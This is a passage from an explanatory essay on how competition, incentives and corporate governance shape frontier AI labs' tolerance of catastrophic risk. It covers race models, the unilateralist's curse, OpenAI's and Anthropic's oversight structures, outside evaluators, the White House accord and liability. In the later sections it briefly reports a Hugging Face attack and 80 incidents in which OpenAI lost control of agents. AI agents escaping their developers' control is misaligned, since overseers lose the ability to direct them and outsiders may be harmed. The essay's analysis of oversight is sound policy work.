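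None of these questions gives respondents a probability to accept or reject. To ask such a question, pollsters would have to specify the harm, the period, the benefits and what would happen if the company held back. They might ask whether people would accept a 1% chance of human extinction by 2040 for a good chance of curing most cancers, if other companies would otherwise take the same risk. They could then change one part at a time. If support rose sharply when they mentioned competitors, much of the public would be reasoning as the leaders say they do. If support barely changed, the leaders could not claim that most people would make the same choice in their place.

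## How competition and selection shape who leads and what they risk

An ordinary person who took over a frontier lab might soon run the same risks as its current chief executive. Investors would expect growth, and competitors close behind would gain ground with every extra month of testing. If so, the leaders' position explains their conduct better than their character does, and replacing them would change little. But leaders are also self-selected, because people choose to found these companies, and those who think the whole project is too dangerous usually do something else.

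### A race without reckless people

A race can make teams behave recklessly even if none of them likes risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

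A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same safety level and each has a 1 in *n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which costs it that amount times 1/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

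*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at total safety if this comes to more than 1. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. The chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%, although every team wants exactly what it wanted before.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to three states of knowledge, with *μ* at 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if teams know no capabilities | Disaster if each knows only its own | Disaster if all capabilities are public |
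|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity lowers the danger in every case here. Information raises it, because a team that knows it is weak can compensate by skimping on safety, as can a leading team that knows a rival is close. More teams usually raise it too, but if capability matters much more than cutting corners (a *μ* of 4), enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams skimp in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

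When capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, capped at 1. With an enmity of 1, a team that leads by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and one that leads by 0.8 chooses 0.8. The two teams have identical preferences, but an observer would call the one with the bigger lead far more responsible.

These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes a single race with a single winner, and an enmity of 1 means that a team considers a competitor's success as bad as the disaster. Few people would hold that view if the disaster were human extinction.

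Later models qualify the results on information and on the number of competitors. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. In this model, learning about rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the risk, because states compete less when they discover they are far apart and harder when they discover they are close. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

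*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts more of it towards speed and makes catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on the size of the market. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a critical market size, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

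A company might build AI it considers dangerous if it expected a rival's to be worse, which is another reason not to infer a leader's values from the decision to build. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan describes a similar puzzle for states. Standard investment theory predicts that a government facing extreme uncertainty will wait, but the United States and China are speeding up while acknowledging that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Tan explains this as a game in which each side moves early to keep the other from moving first.

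### An experiment on character and position

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race of this kind in pairs, each in the role of a company developing a technology. In every round, players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 units, and the two shared it if they tied.

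Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would lose all their earnings. For someone who chose Unsafe in every round, this chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Before the race, the researchers measured each person's appetite for risk with a standard choice among gambles.

Players' appetite for risk did not predict whether they chose Unsafe, and their behavior did not differ significantly between a maximum risk of 60% and one of 90%. The rival's last choice was a better predictor. Among players who were level with their rival and had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who had fallen behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead.

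These results suggest that a lab can behave recklessly without a reckless person in charge, but they are weak evidence about actual labs. The researchers planned to test the effects of risk appetite and the level of risk, and found the effects of rivalry only when they explored the data afterwards. They also cannot tell whether a rival's Unsafe choice caused the next Unsafe choice. The players were members of the public recruited online and risked only their own winnings, whereas a lab's leader also risks other people's lives.

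The experiment also left out the decision to compete, because Fernández Domingos and Han placed their participants in the race, whereas the founders of AI companies chose to enter it. Character might strongly affect who enters, even if it has very little effect on how they behave afterwards.

### Selection by optimism

When several people can each take a step that affects everyone, the one who judges it most favorably is the most likely to take it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this leads to too many harmful steps, even if everyone involved means well.

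Suppose that building a powerful AI is worth −1 to the world, in some unit, and that each company's estimate of its value contains a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. A company wrongly favours building only if its error exceeds +1, which happens 16% of the time. If five companies judge independently, all five correctly decide against building 42% of the time (0.84⁵), so at least one wrongly favours building 58% of the time. No company is selfish and their estimates are right on average, but harm results because the most optimistic company determines whether the AI is built.

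The same calculation applies to a pause that every company must join. If the pause is truly worth +1, each of the five companies wrongly rejects it 16% of the time, so 58% of the time at least one rejects it and prevents the pause.

Sharing information makes these mistakes much rarer. If the five companies pooled their estimates and acted on the average, they would wrongly build only about 1.3% of the time. With a majority vote, they would do so about 3% of the time. But Bostrom and colleagues note that people often still disagree after thorough briefings and joint discussion. The companies' errors are also unlikely to be independent, because frontier labs hire one another's staff and read the same research. If all five made exactly the same error, they would wrongly build 16% of the time, and adding more companies would not increase the danger.

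A company can also correct for the curse on its own. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a person's choice matters only if nobody else acts, which would happen only if everyone else had doubts. Someone in favour should therefore decide as if the others all had doubts, and so be less confident. In one of the post's examples, 15 people each have an impression that is right 75% of the time, and those with a favourable impression should act on it only about 15% of the time. This lowers the chance that somebody takes a harmful step from about 99% to about 43%.

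Bostrom and colleagues derive a rule for someone who starts with no idea whether a step is good or bad. If four people can take the step, each should do so only if their estimate of its value is at least one standard deviation above zero. A lab that followed this rule would require a larger expected benefit before building simply because other labs could also build.

Frontier AI fits the model of the unilateralist's curse imperfectly. Bostrom and colleagues assume that an action has the same value whoever takes it, and that one person acting is enough to bring about the outcome. AI leaders deny the first assumption when they claim that their own company would build more safely than a rival. The curse therefore describes the early decision to start developing powerful AI, or an irreversible release, better than it describes the decision to join a race already under way.

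It is also unclear whether the most optimistic people are in charge. Amodei and Musk have both given estimates of the danger in double-digit percentages, which would be surprising if leaders were selected only for low estimates. Leaders may have come forward because they expected enormous benefits, or because they thought they could manage the danger better than others.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support the case against acting alone. Bostrom and his colleagues concede that a good deal of progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed, but reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. A stronger reply for AI is that every unilateral act in the historical record left somebody alive to judge it, so the record cannot show how often it would be wise to take a unilateral risk of extinction.

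### Private gain and shared loss

A company's owners can lose what they invested, but they do not have to pay for damage beyond the company's assets. If a company worth $2 trillion has a 0.1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $20 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is only $2 billion. A $5 billion precaution that removed the risk would be well worth the money for society, but it would cost the shareholders more than it saved them. Lawyers call a company that cannot pay for the harm it causes "judgment-proof".

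Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examined whether frontier labs are in this position. He took $20 billion as the largest loss that commercial insurers could plausibly cover. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much, but in 2025 a loss of that size might have bankrupted several AI start-ups, possibly including Anthropic, which he valued at about $60 billion. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion when it listed in November 2026, so it could now survive a $20 billion judgment, and its shareholders have more reason to prevent accidents of that size. No company could pay for a catastrophe that killed a large part of humanity, and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction.

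Trout came to doubt that limited assets were the main problem. He guesses that Altman and Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash against a major accident. He gives more weight to competition for customers. Competition pushes labs to fix frequent faults, such as chatbots that invent facts, because customers notice them. It gives labs much less reason to prevent a rare catastrophe, because they can't show customers that they have reduced a tiny chance of disaster.

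His evidence of neglect includes reports that labs rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to be a higher priority. The survey measured what researchers in general want, so it does not show why lab leaders spend what they do. A leader could believe that safety deserves more money and still spend too little on it if competitors spend less.

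Customers also affect how cautious a lab is. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, predicts that businesses and governments will demand safer products than consumers do, because consumers often can't judge the risks and some of the harm falls on other people. A lab that sells mainly to banks might therefore seem more responsible than one that sells a chatbot to teenagers, even if their chief executives would accept the same risks. Customers don't restrain a lab's use of its own models to build better ones. CNAS warns that governments will struggle to manage the dangers of this internal use because it is hard to see from outside.

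A company's pay structure can also reward gambles. An executive at a company worth $1 trillion might have options to buy shares at today's price. If a cautious plan keeps the company at $1 trillion, the options are worth nothing. A risky plan might have an even chance of taking the company to $1.4 trillion or to $400 billion. That lowers its average value to $900 billion, but the executive shares in the gain if the plan succeeds and loses nothing if it fails. Someone who owned shares would prefer the cautious plan. Founders usually own a lot of stock, so this incentive is weaker for them than for executives paid mostly in options.

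Venture capitalists expect most of their investments to fail and a few to cover the losses, so they encourage rapid growth. A young company that grows too slowly can lose its backers and have to close or sell itself. As Trout points out, this makes falling behind feel like a more urgent danger than a rare disaster. A stock market listing may relieve some of this pressure by giving a company enough money to survive a slow year. But it also brings shareholders who can sell within seconds of hearing about a delay, although Anthropic's shares rose when it announced a delay in November.

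### Whether founders are overconfident

Management researchers look for signs of overconfidence in how executives handle their own money. Malmendier and Tate (2008), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, studied what chief executives of large American companies did with their share options between 1980 and 1994. An executive's job and wealth already depend on the company, so a prudent one cashes in valuable options early and invests elsewhere. The study classed executives as overconfident if they held options into the final year even though the shares were at least 40% above the price they would have to pay. The odds that a company would buy another were 65% higher under an overconfident chief executive. Investors also reacted worse to these purchases: the buyer's shares fell by an average of 0.9%, compared with 0.12% for other executives.

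Surveys measure overconfidence more directly. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, asked financial executives to forecast stock market returns and give a range they were 80% sure would contain the result. Across more than 13,300 forecasts collected over ten years, the actual return fell within the range only 36% of the time. Companies whose executives gave ranges that were too narrow tended to invest and borrow more.

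Personal conduct is another measure of risk tolerance. Cain and McKeon (2016), in *CEO Personal Risk-Taking and Corporate Policies*, treated a private pilot's licence as a sign that a chief executive enjoys risk. Companies run by pilots had more volatile share prices, even after accounting for executive pay, and the researchers attributed this partly to debt and acquisitions.

None of these studies examined the heads of AI labs, and their methods would be hard to apply to them. Anthropic's founders sold nearly $2 billion of shares when the company listed. People certain that the price would rise much higher would have been reluctant to sell, but the founders may have kept far more than they sold, and any adviser would recommend selling some shares. Anyone will be able to check Amodei's forecast about AI agents and the internet, but one forecast is too few to measure calibration. A pilot's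 licence is even less relevant, because flying a small plane mostly endangers the pilot.

Trout nevertheless describes the AI industry as full of "overconfident, optimistic founders". He cites two general reviews of research on entrepreneurs, which support the view that founders as a group tend to be more optimistic and tolerant of risk than other people. The reviews don't show that Altman, Amodei, Hassabis or Musk is overconfident. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and he uses his claim about overconfident founders to argue that insurers would improve the industry's decisions. He discloses the connection and says his employer did not fund the research.

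He adds that the company most willing to build powerful AI quickly is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. This is the logic of the unilateralist's curse again, but Amodei's and Musk's estimates don't fit it well. If they are overconfident, it is more likely about their ability to control what they build. An executive can believe that AI has a one-in-five chance of ending in catastrophe and still be too sure that their staff will notice the danger in time. One could test for this kind of overconfidence by comparing a lab's predictions about its safeguards with how they later performed. OpenAI's second pause in 2026 came within weeks of new security measures, which suggests that the company had expected too much of them.

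### The argument for a careful company in front

Some leaders accept that the AI race is dangerous and give that danger as their reason for taking part. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier. A careful company in the lead could test its models for longer, show rivals which precautions work, and speak to governments with more authority than an outsider.

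Whether a careful lab lowers the overall risk by joining the race depends partly on how the other labs respond. Suppose four labs are racing, each is equally likely to build the decisive AI, and that AI would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe whichever of them built it. A careful lab then enters, whose AI would carry a 10% risk. If it has a one in five chance of coming first and the other four do not change, the overall risk falls to 18%. But if its entry makes the others hurry and their risk rises to 23%, the overall risk becomes 20.4%, which is higher than before it entered. The benefit disappears once the others' risk rises by 2.5 percentage points.

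The careful lab can do more good if it is well ahead. With a 50% chance of coming first, it would still break even if the others' risk rose to 30%. But it has to build quickly to gain that lead, and doing so would make the others hurry.

The race models and the experiment give the argument some support. Armstrong and colleagues find that when capabilities are public, a team with a larger lead takes more care. In the experiment, players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper on races between states, also suggests that a big lead can make the trailing state more cautious. If that state is not very capable, or the two are only moderately hostile, it does not use a risky technology until it catches up. Some real conduct also fits the argument, such as Altman's promise to match Anthropic's outside evaluators.

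The same research also contains much of the counterargument. Players who fell behind took more risks, so a careful leader may make others more careless. The calming effect of a big lead also matters little if nobody has one, and Amodei says American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's own safety policy now depends more on what competitors do, as the race models would predict for any company in a close contest.

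Any competitor can make the argument, even one that is no more careful than the rest. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, reduces it to the claim that if we don't build it, they will. "We" and "they" can be any two labs or countries. If five labs each claim to be the most careful, at least four are wrong. All five may be sincere, because each lab's staff see their own precautions every day and know their rivals mainly through rumour and embarrassing news. That may explain the paranoia about competitors that Coxon noticed at Anthropic.

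The argument has also helped create the race. In a 2015 email to Musk, made public through their legal dispute, Altman reasoned that if somebody was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That reasoning led to OpenAI. Amodei and several former OpenAI colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. Each founder could give reasons for distrusting the existing labs, but each also added another competitor. The world would not necessarily be safer without the newer labs, since Google might have raced against Meta or a Chinese company instead.

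One lab can still be more careful than another, and outsiders can check this, as the Future of Life Institute's reviewers tried to do. But Anthropic's lead in their grades does not show that its presence lowers total risk, which depends on how its rivals respond.

A leader who sincerely believes that the most careful company should be in front ought to be willing to help a more careful rival get there. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. The charter suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years, but left the details to be settled case by case. OpenAI is still competing with Anthropic. OpenAI's leaders may think that AGI is further away than that, or that Anthropic is not the more careful company.

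## Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

OpenAI's promise to help a more careful rival has the same weakness as Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause, because the people bound by each commitment decide whether it applies. Critics argue that the limit on risk should not depend on what a handful of executives are willing to tolerate. Their reasons are that these executives can decide to train or release a model that might cause a catastrophe, that most of the harm would fall on people with no say in the decision, and that outsiders cannot verify how much risk the executives accept.

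Someone can accept this argument without thinking that any leader is reckless. When Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. He wanted the world to judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

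### Whether a few executives really decide

Governments, customers and employees all constrain the few executives who run AI labs. The US government kept two of Anthropic's models under restrictions until June 2026, California can fine a company that breaks its own safety framework, and customers can leave a lab whose models misbehave. Skilled employees may have the most power, because a lab cannot train a model without them, though those who own shares may lose money when a release is delayed. But none of these groups is trying to hold catastrophic risk below a particular level, so an executive under pressure from all of them could still accept a 5% chance of catastrophe.

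The claim about harm also needs qualifying, because many of AI's benefits would go to other people too. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argue that spreading AI widely makes it safer. In an essay quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), they compare AI with cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people kept driving. On this view, the public shares in the decision by using the technology and adapting to it. The comparison supports their critics' case at least as much, because governments, not carmakers, wrote the traffic laws, and they had decades of crashes to learn from.

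Outsiders have some evidence of leaders' risk tolerance, but the argument would hold even if that evidence were much better. If Amodei truthfully said he would accept a 3% chance of extinction, people who would accept only 0.1% would still have reason to object. Secrecy leaves them worse off, because they can't tell whether they disagree with him.

Even if executives should not set the limit, governments may not be better at it. President Trump told a White House event in September 2026 that the race for superintelligence would probably have no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. A president who believes that might accept more danger than a lab would. But voters can at least remove a government, and they have no comparable way to remove Altman or Musk. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit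 poll from that month's midterm elections in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, though many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills and not extinction.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI once had an internal check that looked unusually strong. A nonprofit board controlled the company, and its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable shares, then campaigned for his return. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to remove him, left the board.

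Part of the quarrel concerned *Decoding Intentions*, a paper Toner had co-written a month earlier, which praised Anthropic as more cautious than OpenAI. The *New York Times* reported that Altman complained to her that the paper could harm OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended it as academic work. In a 2024 podcast interview, she said Altman had then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. OpenAI's new chair, Bret Taylor, responded by citing a law firm's review, which had concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development did not cause Altman's dismissal.

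Altman had some reason to complain, because a regulator could have quoted a director's criticism against the company. But directors can't oversee a company's risks unless they are free to conclude that it took an unwise one. The public accounts don't show whether Altman objected only to Toner publishing her view or to any criticism from the board. Toner also said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If so, the directors could not have stopped the release, whatever their legal powers.

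The dismissal is poor evidence of Altman's risk tolerance, since the directors complained about his honesty and not about danger. It is better evidence of the limits of a board's power. The directors had the authority to dismiss him, but nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which would have left the board in charge of an almost empty company. A specific safety reason, such as a failed test, might have kept more of the staff on the directors' side, but the directors gave no detailed public explanation during those five days.

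Governments can also pressure a board. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive during a personal scandal in November 2026, and the directors said they did not intend to bring him back. Lau and colleagues report that the board reinstated him within a week of that statement, after pressure from Trump and Vice President JD Vance.

### Who can stop a release now

OpenAI restructured in October 2025 as a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors must consider the public as well as shareholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, then worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). To win the consent of two state attorneys general, OpenAI agreed that the foundation alone would appoint and remove the company's directors, as JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*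 explains. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also stop a product release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, thinks the most important concession is that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they make decisions about safety.

Formally, then, Altman cannot force a release through. But the foundation and the company can share most of their directors. Delaware required only that, within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, not sit on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its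 values on the business. The closest thing to a counterexample is Altman's dismissal, which was reversed after five days.

凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report on Christiano's appointment, adds that the committee has the final say on new models, including Astra, and that its chair, Zico Kolter, had not commented publicly on OpenAI's recent security incidents. Outsiders would learn a lot if they knew who decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. If the committee overruled Altman, its veto works, but if Altman made the decision himself, we still don't know whether the committee would overrule him.

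The committee also depends on staff to warn it. In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under an executive who runs both research and safety, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). The company said this would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in launch decisions. The arrangement may also make it harder for them to object, since their boss is responsible for research as well. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that OpenAI says the team remains.

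At Anthropic, the main check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust elects a majority of the seven directors, but Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that it fills only three seats outright. Shareholders elect another three, and the founders hold a majority of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, who also needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. The trust can therefore count on three votes, one short of the majority it would need to dismiss Amodei or block a release.

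Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. But Dario cannot control the founders' votes alone. The seven founders cast 50.1% of the shareholder vote as a block, and any four of them can decide how, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

After Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's general counsel told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen there. A spokesperson said the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could not remove the chief executive, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the trust's power is still indirect under the 2026 prospectus. This limit reassures investors who fear another boardroom crisis, but it should worry anyone who wants the trust to be able to overrule Amodei.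 The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that Anthropic's directors may also weigh shareholders' financial interests alongside the public's. OpenAI's directors are under a stricter rule when they make safety decisions.

Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council and an AGI Safety Council, but executives lead both, and neither has a published power to overrule Hassabis. Unlike the other labs' leaders, Hassabis has a boss, Pichai, who could stop a release that Hassabis wanted or order one that he opposed. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and could have Pichai replaced. Their control is a weak safeguard if Page really does regard efforts to prevent extinction as sentimental.

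Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta. Musk runs SpaceX, which owns xAI, and SpaceX's stock market listing concentrated power in his hands, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | Who inside could stop a release against the chief executive's wish | What could defeat them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Shared directors; staff and investors who back the chief executive |
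| Anthropic | The trust for three seats, shareholders for three; the seventh needs the trust and a committee | A majority of the board | The trust is one vote short |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, mainly Page and Brin | Pichai or Alphabet's board | Google's commercial interest in the release |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, through his votes | Nobody with a secure power to do so | Zuckerberg can replace directors |
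| xAI | Musk, through SpaceX | Nobody with a secure power to do so | Musk can replace directors |

### Evaluators inside the labs

External evaluators mainly help outsiders check the risk estimate, because they can contradict a leader who understates a model's danger. If a leader openly accepts a 10% risk and an evaluator confirms that figure, somebody else still has to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

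Before any evaluator moved in, METR (2026) had tested the value of such scrutiny by reviewing the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used its models, which METR judged to be weak evidence of the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and questions. METR had no power to make Anthropic act on the criticism it published.

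On 12 September 2026, Amodei and Altman both promised to give evaluators access comparable to an employee's. Their companies then negotiated the terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a Reuters report that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic later became more flexible and announced an agreement with METR in October. OpenAI signed with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* examines the terms of OpenAI's agreements in detail.

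| | Anthropic's agreement with METR | OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR employees | Six people from Apollo for four months; Transluce for six weeks |
| Access | Company hardware, office space and systems, roughly like Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, data, records and researchers, depending on the project; no access to Slack |
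| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | METR's first project covers one large training run |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | Apollo will publish two reports, subject to redactions; Transluce cannot publish results on models used only internally |

thezvi welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but concludes that the company has not kept Altman's promise. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. That restriction matters for judging leaders, because an employee's account of why an executive dismissed a warning may be impossible to confirm any other way. Apollo may at least disclose that OpenAI declined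 to confirm something.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also see the terms as a retreat. They had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI's stated reason for firing them involved sharing information with outsiders. They have a personal grievance, but the terms they object to are public. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase and says they support its commitments under the White House accord.

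Anthropic's terms are closer to what it promised, but they have problems. The first evaluator it named was Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that a group of evaluators wrote an open letter objecting to other significant business ties between evaluators and the labs they assess. Other partners get less access than METR, and those in the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish. Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, notes that Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, but that large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure.

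### Audits, disclosure and the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from six companies, including Amodei, Musk, Pichai and Zuckerberg, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to four layers of control: internal monitoring, a team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

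The accord sets no limit on risk. Auditors are to assess whether a company's controls work as intended, so the company sets its own standard. A company could pass with controls that leave a 5% chance of catastrophe, if that is what its executive designed them to do. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also doesn't name a common auditor or a method of testing. If Musk appointed directors willing to disagree with him, the accord would still be an improvement at a company such as xAI, whose safety framework names nobody to decide how much risk is acceptable.

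The law can require audits, but a company can still write the plan it is audited against. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. SB 315 in Illinois adds outside audits. In June two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, proposed a federal version. Licensed auditors with full access to records, staff and systems would check every six months that the largest labs were following their own safety plans. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that labs could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A lab that broke one rule for a year would owe at most $365 million, which a company worth $2 trillion could treat as a business expense.

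*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the proposal's safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced in July and would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal ones. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan was reworking the bill after the midterms so that it would override only weaker state laws and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, which would let an official refuse a risk that a chief executive was willing to take.

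The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to having companies state their risk tolerance directly. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to defining in advance how they will decide whether a systemic (large-scale) risk is acceptable. They must set measurable tiers of risk, allow a margin for error, and not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable. They also send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so the regulator can ask them to justify their choices. But companies choose the acceptable level themselves, and they may define the tiers by what a model can do rather than by the probability of harm. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

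### Liability and insurance

A court can examine what a company did, whether its public promises were true and whom it harmed without knowing how much risk its leader would accept. For example, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026, alleging that unsafe testing made the company a public nuisance and that it misled the public about its safeguards. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to make changes and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

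CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta blamed an "internal culture" that puts growth before safety, and called the hack one of 80 known incidents. His claim about culture is an inference, like those journalists make about leaders' motives. The incidents are firmer evidence, but they are cases in which OpenAI reported losing control of agents, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified. The claims had not been tested in court when Bonta filed the suit.

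The basic penalty is small. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the court found that OpenAI's foundation and its company each committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000. The court could count violations differently, and an order to surrender profits or stop certain tests could cost far more.

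Compulsory insurance would make labs pay for the risks they take before anything went wrong. Suppose an insurer thinks a lab has a 0.5% chance per year of causing $20 billion of damage. The expected loss is $100 million a year, so the insurer would have to charge at least that. If better safeguards cut the chance to 0.1%, the expected loss would fall to $20 million. The lab could then save $80 million a year by installing them, which would give it a reason to do so even if its chief executive did not care about the danger. But insurers have little data for estimating these probabilities, and somebody has to be able to prevent extinction because no payout could make up for it.

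### The case against outside limits

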